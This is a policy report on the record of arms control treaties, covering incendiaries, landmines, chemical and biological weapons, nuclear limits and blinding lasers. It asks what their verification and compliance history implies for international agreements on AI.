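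Another protocol forbids dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on military targets in populated areas. It allows ground-launched incendiaries if the target is clearly separate from civilians and the attacker takes precautions. The Syrian government and Russia nevertheless used incendiary weapons against civilians in Syria. Israel used white phosphorus in populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009. White phosphorus burns people, but it does not legally count as an incendiary weapon because its main purpose is to create smoke.

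### Replacing a conditional rule with a ban

Mines are the closest thing in the record to an experiment, because many states later replaced the conditional rule with an absolute one. Campaigners first sought a ban through the 1980 convention, but all its members must agree to any change, and only 14 countries supported a ban at its 1995 conference. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

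Members of the Ottawa Treaty promise not to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, which together held more than 55 million mines. The earlier conditional rule achieved nothing comparable, but being unconditional was not the only change the treaty made, since it also covered possession as well as use. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

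The mine ban is also less simple than it looks, because it allows anti-vehicle mines, even those fitted with devices that can kill a person who tampers with them. The cluster munitions convention likewise excludes some weapons that scatter smaller bombs, and Australia secured a definition that let it keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. Scharre and Lamberth think putting the exceptions in the definitions helped, because the public promise remained "no cluster munitions" and the weapon still acquired a stigma. They doubt that drafters could do the same for a new technology, since nobody can predict its details well enough to write the definitions.

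### When one side breaks a rule

The political scientist James Morrow examined how well states kept the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow divided each war into pairs of opposing states, such as the United States and Japan, and rated how well each state complied in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

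Lamberth and Scharre write that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too, and they quote Morrow's conclusion that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Some democracies, however, kept to a treaty longer after an enemy broke it because their domestic institutions made it harder to change course.

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification had no effect on other states' behaviour. Morrow treats a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply, so the difference may partly reflect which democracies chose to ratify.

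Compliance also depended on the type of rule. *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow's book on the study, reports that it varied with how much opportunity individual soldiers had to commit violations. A government can decide not to use gas, but it cannot watch every soldier who takes a prisoner. *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (Morrow 2014) says that individual violations create "noise" that can help break down restraint. The bombers that strayed over London fit this account. An AI system that attacked by mistake could damage an agreement between rivals in the same way.

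Some legal restraints in war apply however the enemy behaves. The Geneva Conventions, for example, require protection "in all circumstances". But as the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues, states and soldiers still expect their enemies to show restraint in return, and this affects what they consider fair.

### How far the record can be trusted

The table is limited evidence that states should prefer absolute rules to conditional ones, because Scharre assigned the outcomes and someone else might have assigned different ones. He rates the rule on incendiary weapons a "mixed success" in the table, but in the accompanying text he groups it with rules that were generally a "miserable failure". He also judges the cluster munitions convention less favourably in the text than in the table.

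There are also only three conditional rules to judge by. If each had the same chance of success as the use bans with known outcomes (7 in 13), all three would still fall short of clear success about one time in ten, even with independent cases. Two of them are protocols to the same convention, so the cases are not fully independent.

The categories are debatable too. The table lists the 1907 rule on undefended cities as a ban on use, but the rule was conditional in practice because an attacker had to judge whether a city was defended. Moving it to the conditional group would make that group's record look even worse. The 1977 convention against using the environment as a weapon, which the table lists as a success, could move as well, because someone has to judge whether effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" enough to be covered. With both moved, 6 of 11 absolute bans with known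 outcomes succeeded, compared with 1 of 5 conditional rules. The gap remains, but one more success among the conditional rules would close much of it.

A harder problem is that states choose the form of the rule, and they may ban weapons they do not much want while writing exceptions for weapons they expect to use. The exceptions would then be a sign that a rule was likely to fail, not the reason it failed. Aircraft and submarines were too useful for the major powers to give up, so a simpler rule might also have failed, or attracted no signatures. Countries that were bombing each other's cities still refrained from using gas against each other. This is some evidence that simplicity has an effect of its own, but it is not decisive, because gas was also less useful than bombs.

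The record also has more examples of restraints on weapons than on technologies with many peaceful uses. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the industrial-age treaties limited particular weapons, or how armies could use them, and did not try to stop the spread of the underlying technologies, such as chemistry and the internal combustion engine. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closer to restraining a dual-use technology, but it lets its members have nuclear power. Nothing in the table closely resembles a cap on training compute. A ban on an AI application that militaries consider especially dangerous would have more precedents.

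### What has happened since 2022

Several of the agreements that the table rates as successes have since weakened or ended. For landmines, the main change was that some members came to value the weapon more. Scharre and Lamberth noted in 2022 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might lead its neighbours to reconsider the ban. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have now left, citing regional security, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026.

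Ukraine, which was at war, stayed in the mine ban treaty but told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the terms do not allow. Landmine Monitor, an annual report from the campaign that promoted the ban, found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines, which broke the rule. Five other members, all at peace, left openly. Any member that had destroyed its stocks must make or buy more mines before it can use them.

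Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. About half of these casualties were in Myanmar, where a civil war continues, and Syria, where people were returning to mined areas after a war. The withdrawals do not explain this rise. The treaty also gained three members and still binds 162 countries. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed and 163 square kilometres of land were cleared in 2025.

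Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries but reports that civilian casualties have risen. *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (Carey, 2026) reports that those wars drove the casualties in 2025. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) found that no signatory had used the weapons, so the ban's main weakness at that time was that important users had not joined.

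New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

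The US–Russian limits on nuclear weapons, rated a success in the table, had lasted in various forms for decades. They needed only two parties because both countries had far more nuclear weapons than anyone else. Scharre and Lamberth warned that China's growing arsenal could end that advantage. With New START gone, all three quantity limits in the table have ended, and the agreements that restrained only capability now have six successes out of 13, down from seven.

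## Why did chemical weapons control need more than a ban on use?

Over about a century, governments banned one way of delivering poison gas, then all use of it in war, and finally the making and owning of chemical weapons. The first two bans still allowed armies to prepare for gas warfare, and some later used gas.

### From gas shells to all gas

Governments at the 1899 peace conference in The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into French trenches. Germany maintained that it had kept its promise because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain released chlorine that September, and both sides later fired gas in shells, which the declaration did cover. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000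 people in the war.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned biological warfare and the use in war of all poisonous gases and any similar liquid, material or device. But it did not forbid anyone to make or store gas. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other countries also attached reservations, saying they would observe the protocol only towards other members and only until an enemy broke it. For them, the protocol became a promise not to use gas first, and they could keep developing and stockpiling it without breaking the protocol.

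### Why armies used gas in some wars and not in others

The main powers in Europe kept large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War. Historians usually attribute their restraint on the battlefield to fear of retaliation, the low military value of gas, or the stigma attached to it.

Whether armies feared retaliation best explains where they used gas. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Iraq, also a party to the protocol, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. None of the victims could retaliate with gas on a similar scale. Scharre and Lamberth argue that, in arms control generally, fear of enemy reprisal rather than international disapproval restrains armies in the heat of war.

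Fear of retaliation could deter a country even when the fear was mistaken. Germany had made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had, but one of its leading chemical experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too.

Gas was also an awkward weapon. It depended on the weather, masks protected trained troops well, and contaminated ground slowed the attacker's own advance. When Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in 1944 to consider using gas on Germany, they advised that it would not be decisive and that Germany might retaliate against British cities. His request suggests that stigma alone would not have stopped him.

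The best case for stigma as a restraint on the use of gas comes from the Pacific war. By 1945, Japan had little means of retaliating against the United States, neither country had ratified the protocol, and gas might have worked well against soldiers in caves and tunnels. The United States still did not use it. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first and said that civilised opinion had outlawed it. Fear of retaliation may also have played some part, because Japan could have used more gas against China.

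A ban on use best protected countries that could already protect themselves. Others had to rely on outsiders to punish the attacker, and outsiders did little. The League of Nations imposed limited sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia and lifted them in 1936, after Italy had won. United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iran had come under chemical attack, but the Security Council never imposed sanctions on Iraq for it. In 1988, Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. Because the Geneva Protocol concerned war between states, lawyers could dispute whether it covered a government's attack on its own citizens.

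### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, applies at a much earlier stage than the protocol. Its members promise never, under any circumstances, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do these things. They must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories they have. The words "under any circumstances" ended the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and members cannot attach reservations to the treaty's articles.

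A ban on possession needs a definition of what nobody may possess, which is difficult to write because some chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water. Phosgene, which probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, is used to make common plastics. Banning both substances would have closed much of the chemical industry, but leaving them off the list would have let armies fill shells with them. Any list would also have been out of date as soon as someone invented a new poison.

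The drafters solved this with the *general purpose criterion*. In the text from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, Article II counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor from which someone can make one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Separate clauses cover munitions and equipment specifically designed to deliver the poison.

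The treaty permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; for protection against chemical weapons; for military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and for law enforcement, including riot control. A toxic chemical held for any other purpose is a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it.

The second half of the test matters because inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can compare the type and amount of a chemical with its stated purpose. A defence laboratory can plausibly say that it keeps a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, for testing gas masks, but not a hundred tonnes. Similarly, a tank of chlorine is much easier to explain at a waterworks than at an artillery depot.

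The Chemical Weapons Convention limits capability, because a government breaks it by making or keeping a chemical weapon, even if it never uses one. But whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended purpose, so the treaty can ban all chemical weapons while factories go on making millions of tonnes of dangerous chemicals for other purposes. A cap on training compute, by contrast, applies regardless of what the model is for.

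### What governments declare and inspectors check

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine how closely governments and inspectors must watch each chemical. People often mistake them for lists of what the treaty bans.

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very little | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
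| 2 | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Moderate, as in inks and dyes | Declarations above set amounts, inspections, no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Phosgene, chloropicrin | Large, as in plastics and soil treatment | Declarations by plants making over 30 tonnes a year, inspections of those making over 200 |

Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules of controlled chemicals. Member states must also declare many plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals in bulk, because someone could convert them to make weapons.

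A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, according to *Information About the Convention* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. OPCW inspectors then check the declaration and watch the destruction. Every year after that, members report on their chemical industries, and the OPCW chooses plants for routine inspection.

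The treaty binds governments, so each member has to pass laws that bind its companies. In Britain, one office collects companies' declarations and handles inspections and licences, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

By early 2013, the OPCW had carried out 5,076 inspections in 86 countries. Of these, 2,677 were at sites connected with chemical weapons and about 2,400 were at industrial sites, or roughly 150 industrial inspections a year. Governments had declared 5,382 industrial sites, so at that rate inspectors would need more than 30 years to visit each one once. The OPCW concentrates on the riskier plants, but its routine inspections still cover only a sample of declared sites and no undeclared ones.

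*Challenge inspections* are meant for everywhere else. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory at short notice. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of what five security agreements can teach AI governance, put the notice at 12 hours and point out that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it.

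The treaty also limits what inspectors can learn. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers or let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way. These rules address Coe and Vaynman's worry about what inspections reveal.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW Executive Council's agenda for July 2025 still included a report on whether staff were ready to conduct one (OPCW, 2025). Governments have reasons not to request one. If inspectors arrive too late or search the wrong building, the accuser is embarrassed and the violator can say it passed. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. The power to request inspections may still deter some governments from cheating, but it can't expose violations if no one uses it.

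### What the treaty has achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not among them. According to NACWC, eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents and have destroyed all of it. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with sarin. The treaty had set a deadline of 2007, extendable to 2012, which both the United States and Russia missed.

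The Geneva Protocol had required no such disarmament. Destroying stocks and factories also made breakout slower, because a government would first have to rebuild them. The treaty was only partly responsible for the disarmament, since the Cold War had ended and both superpowers had agreed to get rid of most of their stocks before the treaty took effect.

The total leaves out weapons that governments hid and weapons that armies left abroad. At the OPCW's conference in November 2026, China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons its army left in China, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

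### Syria's hidden weapons

In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Weeks later, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes by the United States and its allies (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By 2014, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

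Many of the later attacks used chlorine, which Syria could lawfully possess for civilian purposes, and others used sarin. In 2017, a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack and bombed Syria again, with Britain and France, in 2018. That year, OPCW members gave the organisation the power to identify attackers itself, over Russian objections. In 2021, they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. None of these responses removed Assad's ability to make further attacks.

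Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors in. The OPCW sent experts three times between March and June 2025 (OPCW, 2025). In August 2025, chemical weapons specialists from the old regime told the OPCW about a site with undeclared items, but poor security delayed a visit until 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

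The Executive Council had restored Syria's rights by consensus a month earlier, according to Eyon's (2026) report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. Koblentz says the rest of the work is now short of money because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The OPCW had said for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but its inspectors could not find the missing weapons while the government that hid them was in power.

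### Novichok and the limits of a list

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a woman who came across the discarded poison months later died. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and asked the OPCW for a joint investigation. Members voted down the request, HeraldK's *OPCW* reported at the time.

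No Novichok was on any schedule when one was used in Salisbury in 2018. Using it to kill somebody was illegal because the general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals. OPCW members added several Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019. When someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, the OPCW found a similar nerve agent that was not on the amended list. A ban that relied on naming substances would not have covered either agent.

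The criterion defined what was forbidden, but it could not make Russia admit anything. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats over the Skripal attack, and the European Union imposed sanctions after both poisonings. No one requested a challenge inspection. An inspection designed for stockpiles might have found little, since a few grams of poison would have been easy to move before inspectors arrived.

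### Gas in Ukraine

The largest current dispute concerns CS, a common tear gas. In November 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported that a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian trench contained CS. A second report followed in February 2025. The third, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), shows how the OPCW reaches such a finding. Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone, shot at it, and found two grenades in the wreckage. OPCW staff interviewed six people, checked the data embedded in photographs and videos, and confirmed the chain of custody for the evidence. Two laboratories then independently found CS or related chemicals in the grenades.

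The OPCW's first report did not seek to identify where the chemical came from (The Moscow Times, 2024). Ukraine investigated that question itself, with OPCW help, and published a report on 17 November 2026 that linked a September 2024 attack to Russian forces. Ukraine says there have been about 14,000 similar incidents during the war, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent, which Russia denies.

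The OPCW judged that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, which is different from verifying all 14,000 cases. That total is Ukraine's own count. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

*Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the attacks and for the OPCW to help identify those responsible. The OPCW has few other options. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, its members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the United Nations, but Russia has a veto in the Security Council. OPCW members had already declined to re-elect Russia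 to the Executive Council in 2023, but the attacks continued.

### The exception for tear gas

The treaty bans chemical weapons in all circumstances, but its rule on tear gas depends on how the gas is used. Police may use it against rioters, but each member promises "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare", according to the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish research centre on disarmament. Without the exception for police, many governments might have refused to join. The drafters banned tear gas in war partly because soldiers who see a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is lethal and may retaliate with something worse.

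Tear gas is also useful in combat, although it seldom kills by itself. American forces used CS in Vietnam to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. Fenbert reports that Russian troops have allegedly thrown gas grenades into Ukrainian shelters to force soldiers into the open, where conventional weapons can hit them.

The exception for riot control agents weakens enforcement because a government can lawfully make, store and transport CS grenades in large numbers, so inspectors who find a warehouse full of them have not necessarily found a violation. For this one class of chemicals, the convention works much like the 1925 protocol, since a breach usually becomes clear only when somebody uses them in battle.

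The Chemical Weapons Convention also leaves room for argument about what counts as law enforcement or a "method of warfare", a phrase it does not define. The United States has long held that its forces may use tear gas in some defensive situations, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. It took members until 2021 to decide that spraying such chemicals into the air is not a legitimate form of law enforcement, and Russia opposed the decision.

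Attackers used chlorine in Syria and tear gas in Ukraine, both of which the treaty allows people to hold for other purposes. The sarin and Novichok cases show that governments can also keep purpose-made weapons, but only by hiding them. The treaty's purpose test therefore protects civilian industry but prevents inspectors from removing a chemical that is lawful until someone misuses it.

### A similar rule without inspectors

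Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The chemical treaty later used much the same formula. But the biological treaty has no inspectorate or other system for checking compliance, and a member that suspects another of a violation can only consult that member or complain to the Security Council.

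The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began defecting in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

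Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. Members negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose companies' trade secrets.

Inspections might have caught less than this comparison suggests. A vaccine plant and an anthrax plant can use the same fermenters, and a government can destroy its stock and regrow it from a tiny sample. Assad also hid bombs from inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty. Even so, the OPCW could say publicly that Syria's declaration contained inconsistencies, while no international body was responsible for checking the Soviet Union's claims about its laboratories.

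### How far the comparison carries to AI

Wasil and colleagues think AI agreements can learn a good deal from this history. They argue that an agreement would need strong verification, technical staff who can keep up with new discoveries, and some benefit for countries that join. The OPCW supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry, and an AI body could likewise share safe applications of AI. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more intrusive checks only if those governments believe the danger is serious.

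Sceptics of AI arms control argue that governments will find AI exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology that companies develop mainly for civilian purposes. Scharre and Lamberth, who describe this argument, agree that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but they think states could restrict some specific uses.

An inspector can infer a purpose more easily from a stock of chemicals than from a large general AI model. This is a bigger difference than civilian use, because most of the chemical industry is civilian as well. Suppose a treaty counted an AI model as a weapon unless its owner held it for a permitted purpose and its type and size fit that purpose. That rule might work for specialised models, since a company that schedules hospital appointments would struggle to explain why it had a model trained to design toxins. But the developer of a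 large general model could truthfully name hundreds of lawful purposes, and the model's size would fit all of them.

Chlorine also comes in separate batches, so if a factory sends one tank to a waterworks and another to a plastics plant, an inspector can ask about each. Model weights can't be separated by purpose in this way, because a single set serves all its purposes at once.

It is also harder to verify that an AI model has been destroyed than a chemical weapon. Destroying the declared chemical stockpiles took 26 years, but inspectors could watch it happen. Someone can delete a model in seconds, but nobody can be sure that no copy remains. In this respect, AI is closer to biological weapons, which people can regrow from a sample. Computing chips are more like chemical stocks because officials can count them, which is one reason many proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips.

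A purpose test would also do little about accidents, a weakness Baker sees in use bans. The chemical treaty does not need to stop a well-meaning factory from poisoning a town by mistake, because ordinary safety law deals with that. The case for a limit that ignores purpose is stronger for an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

People who would start with a use ban can take some hope from this history. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found that an existing rule on a weapon can make later arms control more successful, unless new technology makes the weapon more useful. The Geneva Protocol preserved a principle that governments could build on. But a treaty with inspectors came into force only 72 years later, when most major armies had little use for gas. Armed forces are already building AI into their operations, and Scharre and Lamberth note that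 widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate.

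## Why has the ban on blinding lasers held?

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. The ban, Protocol IV to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, dates from October 1995 and took effect in July 1998. Nobody has shown that any country has broken it, although it doesn't provide for inspections. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore present it as a model, and the draft superintelligence treaty also cites it.

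### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone.

"Specifically designed" means the test is what the weapon's makers intended, not how powerful the beam is or what injury it causes. The negotiators disagreed about the phrase, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the talks. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and Britain would have preferred "primarily". On either reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function. The United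 States said the word also covered weapons for which blinding was only one function, and the ICRC urged the delegates to write that into the text.

"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The term leaves out people looking through binoculars or gun sights, who are in more danger because the lenses concentrate the beam. "Permanent blindness" means an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to be 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200 feet. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blurring, whereas lasers destroy parts of the retina. The delegates kept the scale because it was the only internationally recognised measure, and one delegation said its weapons designers needed a number.

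The protocol leaves a good deal alone:

| Laser or act | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Rangefinders and devices that mark targets | Lawful, but governments must take feasible precautions against blinding people |
| Dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily | Lawful unless their makers also designed them to blind permanently |
| Lasers that disable cameras and other sensors | Lawful, even if they sometimes blind someone |
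| Blinding as a side effect of legitimate use | Outside the prohibition |
| Lasers that burn or kill people | Outside the protocol, though the general laws of war apply |
| Building or storing a blinding laser | Not forbidden |

Binoculars are a disputed case. The protocol allows lasers "used against optical equipment", but Doswald-Beck points out that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them and leaves the binoculars undamaged. She argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental.

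Sweden and the ICRC originally proposed banning any use of lasers to damage people's eyesight, whatever the device. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the negotiators should worry about the victims instead. In the compromise, Article 1 bans only laser weapons designed to blind, and governments must train their forces to avoid blinding people with other lasers. A soldier who deliberately shines a rangefinder into an enemy's eyes might therefore not breach Article 1, because rangefinders aren't designed to blind. Doswald-Beck thinks that a government that ordered soldiers to do this would violate its duty to take precautions.

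Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four others refused, saying that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that a production ban would need intrusive checks. Austria proposed that members at least consult one another about problems, but the talks ran out of time for that too. The negotiators left inspections out, which avoided the conflict between inspections and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

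### How the ban came about

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few states that were interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought they were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied how the weapons would work. They also compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Most participants in the last meeting wanted a new rule, although they disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding.

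An opportunity came when France requested a conference to review the 1980 convention, mainly because of landmines. Sweden pressed the other governments to leave room for lasers on the agenda. The ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed any protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate saying that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

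By then, two weapons were close to sale. In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that Norinco advertised it as able "to injure or dizzy" eyes and claimed it could injure them from two to three kilometres. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which clipped onto a rifle. The Army described it as a way to find and disable enemy optics, but it could burn a person's retina from about 900 metres.

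In May 1995, Human Rights Watch published a report detailing ten American laser weapon programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry. The Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes on 31 August. The next day, Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and announced that the United States would support a ban. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and the ICRC's own lobbying with prompting the Pentagon to review its policy.

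Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had chosen wording such as "unenhanced vision" to protect the existing programmes. But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop work on the Laser Countermeasure System. The Army had spent $23 million on it and planned to spend another $17 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Governments adopted the protocol eight days after the order. China, which had not taken a position before the conference, welcomed the result, and Norinco appeared to withdraw its laser from the market.

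When the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but seemed to be converting other blinding lasers into dazzlers.

### Compliance since 1995

A United Nations treaty record lists 109 parties to the protocol, including the United States, which joined in 2009. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Crootof wrote that no member had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no armed forces had fielded such lasers, although many could have built them.

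These statements are plausible, but nobody has the job of checking them. It is also uncertain whether the protocol banned blinding lasers before their first use, as is often said. The 1995 Human Rights Watch report quotes a US military intelligence centre that thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured people's eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. Britain had also put a device called the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s.

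Governments have since accused one another of pointing lasers at their crews. The United States said in 2018 that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen. In 2023, the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. In 2025, Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea, and Britain accused a Russian ship of aiming lasers at British pilots north of Scotland. China and Russia rejected the accusations.

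Even if all of these accusations are true, they do not establish a violation. None of the accusers reported permanent blindness or showed that anyone had designed the laser to cause it. The incidents also took place outside armed conflict between the countries involved. Austria had proposed that the protocol also apply in peacetime, but the negotiators limited it to international and civil wars.

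Meanwhile, much more powerful lasers have entered service. In December 2025, Israel's armed forces received Iron Beam, which burns through rockets and drones. Britain plans to put a similar weapon, DragonFire, on a warship from 2027, and the US Navy has fitted several destroyers with dazzlers that blind the cameras on drones. The protocol permits these weapons because their makers designed them to target machines. Their beams can still injure anyone in their path, so the duty to take precautions will matter more as the weapons spread.

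### Why states have kept to it

The ban may have held mainly because few armies wanted the weapons. By 1995, the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield lasers without fully fielding one. A gunner had no easy way to tell whether the beam had hit its target, or by how much it had missed. When the Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, it said that the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else.

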